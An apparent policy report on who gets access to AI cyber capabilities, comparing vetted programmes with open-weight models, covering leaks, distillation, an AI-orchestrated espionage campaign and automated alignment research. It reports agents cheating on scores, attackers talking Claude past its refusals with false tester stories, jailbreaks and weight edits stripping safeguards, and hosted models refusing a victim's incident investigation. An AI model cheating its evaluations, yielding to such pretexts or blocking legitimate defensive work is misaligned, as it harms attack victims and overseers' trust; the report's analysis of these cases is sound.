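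Fellowships offer more to a few people. Anthropic's Fellows Program has produced several studies on automating safety research. One of them, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), describes an agent that finds and repairs safety failures in models, and the agent's code is public. One of the paper's three authors works at Anthropic. Fellows can do valuable research, but a fellowship is a poor fit for someone who wants to investigate the company that runs it, because that company admits and supports the fellows.

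### Models that do the research

The same programme produced the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which tested whether AI agents can correct bad behaviour in other models. It covered ten failures, such as flattery, deception and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores, improve their methods and try again for up to 48 hours.

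According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a further test the agents never saw. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, given up to eight hours each, proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the humans.

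The comparison favored the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods per failure and were judged on the best one, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the comparison as direct. They conclude more modestly that agents can supply many promising methods for humans to refine.

The corrections may also have made the models worse at following instructions. All ten corrected models scored lower on a test of this skill, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The experiment was designed to reject any method that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but with so few test questions it could miss a drop of that size. A developer would want a larger test before using these methods in a product.

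The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by repeating a run in the hope of a better score. None of these attempts became a reported result. The bigger limitation is that every failure in the study had a benchmark. The study offers little evidence about the harder cases that *Can we safely automate alignment research* discusses, in which people cannot easily judge whether the research is good and the AI researcher may be scheming against them.

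### Whether outside groups can do the same

Outside groups can already do much of this. Opus 4.8 is a public model, and anyone can download the small models it corrected. Wen, Qiu and colleagues have published the code for an earlier system of this kind in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

The agents are also affordable. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960 per failure, or under $10,000 for all ten, plus the cost of renting processors to train the models. If METR spent a tenth of its $71 million on such agents, it could pay for almost 1.8 million hours of their work, far more than it would have people to check.

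Groups that work this way can publish without signing an evaluator's contract, so no developer can demand redactions. They still need an account with the company whose model does the research, which is another reason to want a safe harbour.

Outside groups cannot replicate the last part of the study, in which Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early checkpoint of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and raised the checkpoint's safety score to 65 per cent, close to the finished model's 72 per cent. An outside group could pay for Sonnet 5, but only Anthropic can provide the checkpoint. Independent replication is most needed for this experiment because it is the closest to how developers may soon train their models.

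Outside safety groups could fall further behind if developers keep their best models for their own research. *Model access for third-parties* argues that giving these groups the same models as a developer's staff should be a top priority, because it would let them direct billions of dollars' worth of AI work towards safety. The vetted programmes for security and biology would not give them equal access, because they offer neither checkpoints nor the models a company uses only internally.

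### What open weights can replace

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has every kind of deep access to it except early checkpoints, which the final weights do not include. Nobody has to approve the project or its staff, and the developer cannot end it after six weeks.

However, the best open-weight models may be less capable than the best closed ones. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures first appear in the most capable models, or are so minor in weaker models that nobody has built a test for them. Researchers who study only open models could miss these failures until someone releases a more capable model.

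The lag matters less for research on methods. Researchers can use an open model to develop a technique for detecting lies from activations, because they can train a known lie into the model and check whether the technique finds it. They would still have to test the technique on a closed model before relying on it there, but it would already have worked at least once. This is especially useful to an evaluator like Apollo, which has only four months at OpenAI.

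Open weights don't help evaluators find out what happened inside a particular company. Part of Apollo's assignment is to check the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use, and for that it needs OpenAI's records. Investigating the prototype that attacked Hugging Face also required internal records.

As long as access is voluntary, evaluators will need the developer's cooperation to answer these questions. GovAI suggested that governments could require developers to let outsiders study models in wide use. Such a law would also need to cover internal models, because one limited to widely used models would not have covered the Hugging Face prototype.

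## When the wrong people get in

OpenAI and Anthropic have run their security programmes for less than a year, so the public record of failures is short. Cobalt Strike, an older security tool, has a much longer one. Together, these records suggest four ways an attacker can get a restricted capability, and each needs a different control.

| Route | What goes wrong | Control meant for it |
|---|---|---|
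| False identity | An attacker passes as a defender, under a false name or with a false purpose | Identity checks and proof of authorisation |
| Stolen account | An attacker uses an approved user's login or API key | Phishing-resistant login and short-lived keys |
| Insider | Someone with legitimate access misuses or shares it | Access only for staff who need it, background checks and monitoring |
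| Copied model | An attacker gets the model itself or trains an imitation on its answers | Hosting, protection of the weights and limits on bulk use |

Jailbreaking is a separate problem because it lets a user bypass the model's safeguards without passing the vetting. Anthropic understood this to be the US government's concern in June 2026.

### Cobalt Strike

Penetration testers use Cobalt Strike, a 2012 program, to imitate an attacker who has already broken into a network. Its owner, the security company Fortra, vets buyers and holds them to usage restrictions and export controls. Even so, criminals have favoured pirated copies since the mid-2010s, according to Britain's National Crime Agency, which later led a police operation against them. The legal versions come with training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use the copies.

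Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links these copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Hospitals had to cancel procedures and delay chemotherapy. Microsoft also saw groups acting for foreign governments use the copies, including groups from Russia and China.

These criminals stole older versions of Fortra's program and altered them to run without a licence, so Fortra could have lost control of its product even if its vetting staff had turned away every dishonest applicant.

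On 31 March 2023, a US federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a nonprofit through which health organisations share threat warnings, to disrupt the servers that criminals used to control infected computers. In *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals*, Pallardy quotes Health-ISAC's security chief, Errol Weiss, who hoped to slow the criminals down and make them distrust one another, though neither he nor Microsoft expected the order to stop them.

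Police in several countries followed in the last week of June 2024, acting against 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86 per cent) were offline. The National Crime Agency and its partners had worked on the case for more than two and a half years. ITPro's *Hundreds of Cobalt Strike servers have been taken offline* reports that the police promised similar action for as long as criminals kept abusing old versions.

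In March 2025, Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years (*Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%*, 2025). Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 domains. By then, Fortra says, malicious servers stayed online after detection for an average of less than one week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

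Fortra gave no counts to support the 80 per cent figure, which could only include copies that somebody had noticed. The number of copies noticed would also fall if criminals hid them better or switched to another tool. The takedowns probably made Cobalt Strike harder to abuse, since police counted hundreds of servers that went offline, but ransomware attacks did not necessarily fall by a similar amount. The improvement also came roughly ten years after pirated copies became popular.

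### Copying a hosted model

Once a criminal has a working copy of Cobalt Strike, Fortra cannot switch it off. The company can make new versions harder to crack, but the old ones keep working. With a hosted model, the developer can cut off an intruder by closing the account.

The closest equivalent to a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike would be model weights stolen from the developer or its cloud provider, and recovering from that theft could be even harder. Investigators found the pirated copies because criminals used them to control victims' computers from servers on the internet. Someone with stolen weights could run the model on private machines, where investigators would have nothing to look for until an attack began.

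An attacker can also make an imperfect copy of a hosted model by distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven AI companies in China of doing this to Claude. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, collected more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba moved its requests to another group. These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, so they need independent confirmation.

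Anthropic saw no such attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Vetting probably helped, because distillation on this scale takes a huge number of requests. Alibaba's campaign averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, which would be hard to hide in a programme that limits a testing team to 75 users. Classifiers seem to have helped too. Anthropic says another company, Zhipu, tried to copy Fable's cyber capabilities, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model.

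Restricting the strongest model solves only part of the problem. Anthropic's research suggests that a model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its answers, can gain dangerous cyber or biology skills even if few of those answers concern these subjects. The frontier model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. A company could therefore improve an unsafeguarded model by training it on answers about ordinary programming, which no security programme restricts.

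### Spies who claimed to be testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, the company's generally available coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) confirms "a handful of successful intrusions".

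The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented data, such as passwords that did not work, which hindered the operators.

The operators needed no special approval to use Claude Code, so nobody at Anthropic had checked their story. An identity check would have forced them to produce documents for a real or invented firm, which would probably have stopped a casual criminal. But a state intelligence service can create a company, wait a year and hire certified testers, so it might have met even the written requirements for Anthropic's current Red Team Access. The check would still have made the operation slower and more expensive.

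Proof of authorisation would have been much harder to fake. The operators claimed to be testing organisations that had never hired them, and a call to almost any of the 30 organisations could have exposed the lie. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to make such calls routinely. Anthropic asks company and government teams to confirm that someone approves each test, but a spy would falsely confirm it. OpenAI's plan to record which systems a customer may test comes closer to proof, if someone checks the list with the systems' owners.

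Monitoring was the control that worked. Each task looked legitimate by itself, but the sustained activity eventually exposed the operators. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims. By then the group had broken into several organisations.

These controls work better together. If Anthropic had known a supposed testing firm's clients, it could have compared them with the targets in the firm's requests. Targets such as government agencies and chemical manufacturers in several countries would have stood out much earlier than a general pattern of heavy use.

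Vetting is useful only if the public model refuses the work that vetted users can do. If Claude Code had remained as permissive as it was in 2025, the spies would have had no reason to apply for vetted access. The classifiers on today's public models and the checks on applicants therefore depend on each other.

A record of legitimate security work does not prove that an applicant is honest. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, he had the kind of record Anthropic looks for in individual researchers who apply for Defense Access.

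### Stolen keys

The same report describes a group of criminals who stole a victim's API keys for AI services from the victim's software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

Better identity checks would not have helped here, because the customer was genuine. A physical security key would not have helped either, since it protects only a person's login. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their API keys every seven days, which would have cut the three weeks to one at most, unless the thieves could steal the replacement from the same supplier. The short-lived credentials required from 15 December should reduce the time further. OpenAI's list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber protects against the same kind of theft.

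### The report about Mythos Preview

In the best-known report of unapproved people using a restricted model, Bloomberg wrote in April 2026 that members of a private group on the chat service Discord had been using Claude Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, writes that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group also used information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published the story, about two weeks after the announcement.

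Anthropic has confirmed only that it was investigating, not that the group used the model. It said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's systems, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. The company had no evidence that the access went beyond those systems.

Bloomberg based its account on documents and an unnamed source. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models and had given Mythos only harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. No outcome of Anthropic's investigation appears to be public, so these claims remain allegations.

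If the account is accurate, the weakness was in Anthropic's own supply chain, not among the Glasswing partners, so better vetting of partners would not have prevented the leak. Contractors who test models need the same restrictions as customers who use them, including managed devices and access only to the models their work requires.

Monitoring for attacks would probably also have missed the group, because a request for a simple website looks harmless no matter who sends it. Besides dangerous prompts, a developer has to watch for signs of a shared account, such as unfamiliar devices or several people using one login.

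David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The risk does grow with each person given access. But a leak to a Discord group is not evidence for his other conclusion, that China must already have broken in. The June report that a China-linked group used Mythos 5 remains unconfirmed.

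Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. This is consistent with the claim that the Discord group meant no harm. But the finding covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and if Bloomberg is right, the company missed two weeks of unauthorised use of its most restricted model.

### Bans and expulsions

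Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules, after automated safeguards or its investigators had identified them. Most of that period came before the company had a programme for vetted users, so the number is weak evidence of how often approved members turn out to be attackers.

There appears to be no public report that Anthropic has expelled a member of Glasswing or the Cyber Verification Program. Perhaps no member has done anything serious enough. Anthropic may also have missed the misuse or removed members quietly, since companies rarely announce that they gave access to the wrong customer. Anthropic could help outsiders judge by publishing how many members it has suspended, how the misuse happened and how long it took to notice, without naming anyone.

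## Open-weight models in defenders' hands

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot vet the people who use it or revoke their access. This helps attackers, but it also helps defenders whose requests a hosted model refuses or who are not allowed to send their data to another company. The best-documented case comes from the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

### How Hugging Face investigated its break-in

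Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models when it did not yet know whose models they were. The company wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, work out the order of events, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face first tried leading hosted models. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which kept the attackers'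 data and the credentials in-house. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open-weight models, so it had a reason to tell this story. But it also wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model, test it on their own machines, and have it ready before an attack.

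Vetted access in advance might have spared Hugging Face the refusals, but the log would still have gone to another company's computers.

Detailed public accounts like this one are rare. That is weak evidence that such cases are rare, since an organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to tell anyone and may not want to admit it was attacked.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can download an open-weight model without applying for access. A freelance penetration tester who cannot get Anthropic's Red Team Access, or an eight-month-old testing firm that has to wait for it, can use the same open-weight model as a large bank. A team that discovers an attack on a Saturday night can start using the model at once if it already has suitable hardware.

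An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself can use it without showing its code or incident data to anyone outside. Many people instead rent open-weight models from hosting companies, which is easier but means sending prompts to an outsider. A model on local machines also works on isolated networks, which have no internet connection. Operators of power stations and military systems use such networks to keep intruders out. Hosted models can't be used on these networks.

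Defenders can also fine-tune the model. For example, a company with millions of lines of code in an unusual programming language can train it further on that code. A team with the weights can also decide for itself how permissive the model should be, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decide this for customers of their hosted models.

Once a team has a copy of an open-weight model, no developer or government can switch it off the way Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this as a benefit because providers cannot change or withdraw a model that an organisation has built its work on.

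Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* points out that a model that needs ten runs to find a flaw is still worth using if each run costs a tenth as much. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, so it benefits when cheap models work well in them.

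The company also found that GLM-5.2 was good at finding one common kind of flaw, in which a website shows a user someone else's records without checking whether they have permission. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, compared with 37 per cent for the best Claude model. GLM-5.2 cost about 17 cents for each flaw found, an eighth of the price of leading models. The two-point difference is too small to show that GLM-5.2 was better, but it was good enough to be useful at that price.

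### What open release costs

Attackers can download the same open-weight models as defenders and remove their safeguards, which in recent models have been weak already. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested Z.ai's next model for Anthropic and bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers also altered the model's weights so that it refused less but could still do most of its normal work.

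Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but independent testers had similar experiences. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks. Weak safeguards are part of why GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face, so safeguards strong enough to stop attackers might also have blocked the company's investigation.

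Nobody can monitor private copies of open-weight models. Anthropic's monitoring exposed the spies who used Claude Code in 2025, but if they had run an open-weight model on their own servers, its developer, such as Z.ai or DeepSeek, would have had no activity to examine. The lack of monitoring also makes it hard to know how often criminals use such models.

The hardware is expensive too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, almost 90 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. A large company or a foreign intelligence service can afford this, but a town water utility probably cannot, and being able to download a model is of little use to a defender who cannot run it. Smaller models need less memory. When a reader asked in the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure whether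 small organisations could manage without a large server, another replied that four desktop AI computers would run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of investigation. That reply is weaker evidence than a test.

Z.ai tried to reduce the risk by combining open release with vetted access. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights.

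Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that it said it had found in 269 open-source projects, and planned to limit sensitive exploit features to vetted partners (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Two weeks is very little time to fix so many flaws, since maintainers had needed about that long to fix each serious bug from Mythos Preview. Once the weights are public, Z.ai can restrict exploit features only in the version it hosts.

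### Small open models and the flaws Mythos found

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE argued that much smaller models could do a lot of the same work. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test on some of the flaws that Anthropic had used to promote Mythos. All eight models AISLE tried detected the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. Another small open model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

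However, AISLE gave the models the relevant pieces of code and hints. Finding a faulty function is much easier in a few dozen lines of code than in an operating system with millions. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that the study did not show that someone could point a cheap model at a large codebase and get the same results as Mythos. It adds that the models only had to explain how an attack might work, whereas Mythos built working exploits.

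In a discussion of the same critique on the forum LessWrong, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, called the tests of small models "toy experiments". He said critics should judge the company by the previously unknown flaws it had found in real software. AISLE says it has found 15 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenSSL. Those findings are good evidence that AISLE's complete system works, but they don't show how much of the work a small open model could do. AISLE sells security products built around such a system, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

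Fort's argument for small models depends on their price. He writes that "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" will find more bugs than a brilliant one who has to guess where to look. If a model is cheap enough, a defender can show it every function in a program, one at a time, without knowing where the flaw is. This could work only if false alarms stay rare. With a million functions and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a person would have to reject 10,000 reports, more than most maintainers could read. AISLE's test therefore gives defenders a reason to try cheap, broad scanning, but it is weak evidence that the method already works.

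The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that AISLE and a second group left open the possibility that Mythos is better at building exploits that attackers could actually use.

### Publishing the system around the model

A model used to find software flaws usually works inside a larger system that chooses the code to examine, runs tests, checks whether suspected flaws are real and tries out patches. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a competition for such systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025. The finalists' systems found and patched flaws without human help, and the finalists agreed to publish their systems' code. But many systems relied on hosted models whose weights remained secret, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

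A defender who downloads one of these systems can therefore read and change every part of it except the model, but must accept the model provider's safeguards, prices and data rules. Replacing the hosted model with an open one removes this dependence, though the results may be worse.

Open-weight models may be only slightly worse for defenders than restricted ones. Drew Dennison, Semgrep's chief technology officer, told SC Media that his company's results depended more on the system around the model than on the choice of model. A system that directed the model to exposed parts of the code did much better than simply asking it to find bugs. If this holds more widely, publishing good systems could help defenders more than a slightly stronger model would. Attackers can download the systems too, but the parts that write and test patches are of little use to them.

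### How far open models lag

The usefulness of open weights to both sides depends on how soon they catch up with closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the overall lag at about four months in May 2026. General ability is only a rough guide to security work, so the more relevant measurements are these:

| Tester and test | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
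|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

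AISI looked for the closed model whose results were closest to the open model's and counted the months between their releases. Each model got five attempts at each of AISI's 70 separate tasks, which range from problems a data analyst could solve to ones that need more than ten years of security experience. Each model also got ten runs at the simulated attack that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had sometimes completed. That attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

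AISI summarises the lag as four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month range slightly understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag in the simulated attack, which must be more than seven months. The model did worse in that test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models at security work even then.

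AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall because it lacks a particular skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the result does not show which. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. CAISI, the American testing centre, independently judged GLM-5.2 to be similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, which supports the four-month figure.

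Barry reports Epoch's estimate of the lag for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It is longer than AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, but the two used different tests, so the difference doesn't show that open models fell further behind over the summer. All of these measurements also describe the past, and AISI warns that its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large improvement that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

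### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

In July, Dennison told SC Media that no open-weight model came "close" to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit. That month AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

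Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in AISI's simulated network attack. It finished one run in ten and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. The simulated network has no active defenders, so finishing it shows only that a model can attack a small, poorly protected company.

GLM-5.3 came much closer a month later. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find several unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Anthropic has an interest in making an unrestricted competitor look dangerous, but it also had to admit that a free model had many of the abilities it had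 kept from the public.

Broader tests are less favourable to GLM-5.3. Epoch's index puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios in tests by the company Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, although memorised code may have helped. Z.ai's own figures are less useful here because they compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview's stronger successor, Mythos 5, which clearly outperformed it.

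GLM-5.3 appears to have matched Mythos Preview at exploiting V8, but probably not at security work in general. It did so less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sooner than the company had expected.

Closed models have meanwhile improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best general model in the summer, never broke in.

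### The marginal-risk argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what attackers can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Showing that an open model can help a criminal is not enough, because a web search can help one too. The assessment also has to account for existing defences.

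In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had already argued for more caution. They accept that openness has worked well for most software, but argue that some future models will be too dangerous to publish because release can't be undone. They suggest other ways to get many of the same benefits, such as giving outside researchers controlled access.

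GLM-5.2 supports Kapoor and colleagues' argument. Its security skills were similar to those of a Claude model that had been on sale for four months, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. It gave attackers these skills without a hosted model's safeguards, but its best-known use so far was to help the victim of an attack by closed models. That incident also weakens the case for replacing open weights with controlled access, because hosted models had the necessary skills but their safeguards blocked the work.

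The added risk from GLM-5.3 is easier to demonstrate. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the patch gap, the time between a fix being published and reaching users' computers. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards blocked the work. Previously, few attackers could attempt this because it took either a lot of time and expertise or special access to a leading closed model.

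The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation, and a similar sum on Chrome without success. A real attacker would also have to get people to visit the malicious page. The work helped defenders too, because attacks on the latest versions needed a second, previously unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

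Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that even publishing the weights of Mythos in April would have been more or less "fine". GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called Black October and which included flaws in the coding platform GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits that he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be the wrong word for a period of expensive, forced repairs.

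Black October does not settle the argument, because the rise in disclosures could have come from attackers with better tools or from thousands of defenders scanning their code with new models. Even where criminals did use AI, it is hard to find out whether they used GLM-5.3, a jailbroken hosted model or something else. Lambert's earlier argument had the same weakness, since an absence of visible harm after one month is poor evidence when nobody can monitor the copies.

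Marginal risk is still the right thing to measure, but the result depends on which existing models a release is compared with. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers gained help building exploits that safeguards on public hosted models were meant to block. The next open model of similar strength will add almost no risk, because GLM-5.3 is already available. Developers who compare each new model only with the last one could therefore justify every release in a long series, even if together the releases made attackers far more capable.

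## Speed, reach and fairness compared

When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders got the model on the same day. Vetted access is meant to give defenders the model first, but somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. The table compares open weights with the main vetted-access schemes as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Scheme | Who decides | Time to admission | Known reach | Can the developer withdraw access? | Cost to the user |
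|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (April to October) | Anthropic, by invitation | No applications | About 200 organisations | Yes | Free credits, then $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Anthropic | Two days (target) | No public figure | Yes | Any paid plan; Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Anthropic | Two weeks (target), currently longer | No public figure | Yes | Same token prices, on an Enterprise or API plan |
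| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Anthropic with the US government | No target | Former Glasswing members and an unknown number of others | Yes | Same as Red Team Access |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red | OpenAI | No known target | "Thousands" of people | Yes | A paid plan, plus a physical security key for individuals |
| Biology programmes | Anthropic or OpenAI | No known target | No public figure | Yes | Varies |
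| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Negotiated case by case | A handful of organisations | Yes | Usually none |
| Open weights, such as GLM-5.3 | Nobody | As long as a download takes | Unknown | No | Free file, plus hardware or a hosting fee |

Nearly all of these numbers come from the developers, and the most important ones are missing. Outsiders can't tell whether Defense Access has 500 members or 50,000.

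### The head start in days

A defender's head start is the date when attackers get an equivalent capability minus the date when the defender gets access. It is negative if attackers get there first. Access alone protects nobody, so the useful part is what remains after the defender has found a flaw, fixed it and installed the fix:

*useful head start = (attackers' date − admission date) − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)*

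Defenders first got access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The simplest estimate of when attackers would get comparable capability adds the open-weight lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for earlier models, which gives 7 August to 7 November. On that estimate, Glasswing's April partners had a head start of four to seven months, and the partners that Anthropic announced on 2 June had about two to five. Organisations that applied on 6 October, when Anthropic opened its Mythos models to applicants, did so somewhere between two months after the attackers' date and one month before it.

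The release of GLM-5.3 has since narrowed the range. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, Axios reported. The company published the weights after two weeks of safety tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, which puts their release around 28 August. GLM-5.3 built exploits for Chrome's V8 engine about as often as Mythos Preview did, so 28 August is a reasonable estimate of when attackers could first use that skill.

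The time to subtract depends on the software, and Firefox is close to the best case because users only have to restart the browser once a patch is released. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 Firefox security patches and found that the median patch took 19 days to reach a release. Before that, maintainers needed an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. If finding and confirming the flaw takes a week, and most users take another week to restart, the total is 47 days.

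Business software takes much longer to fix, typically many weeks or months according to Anthropic. If installation takes 90 days instead of seven, the total rises from 47 days to 130.

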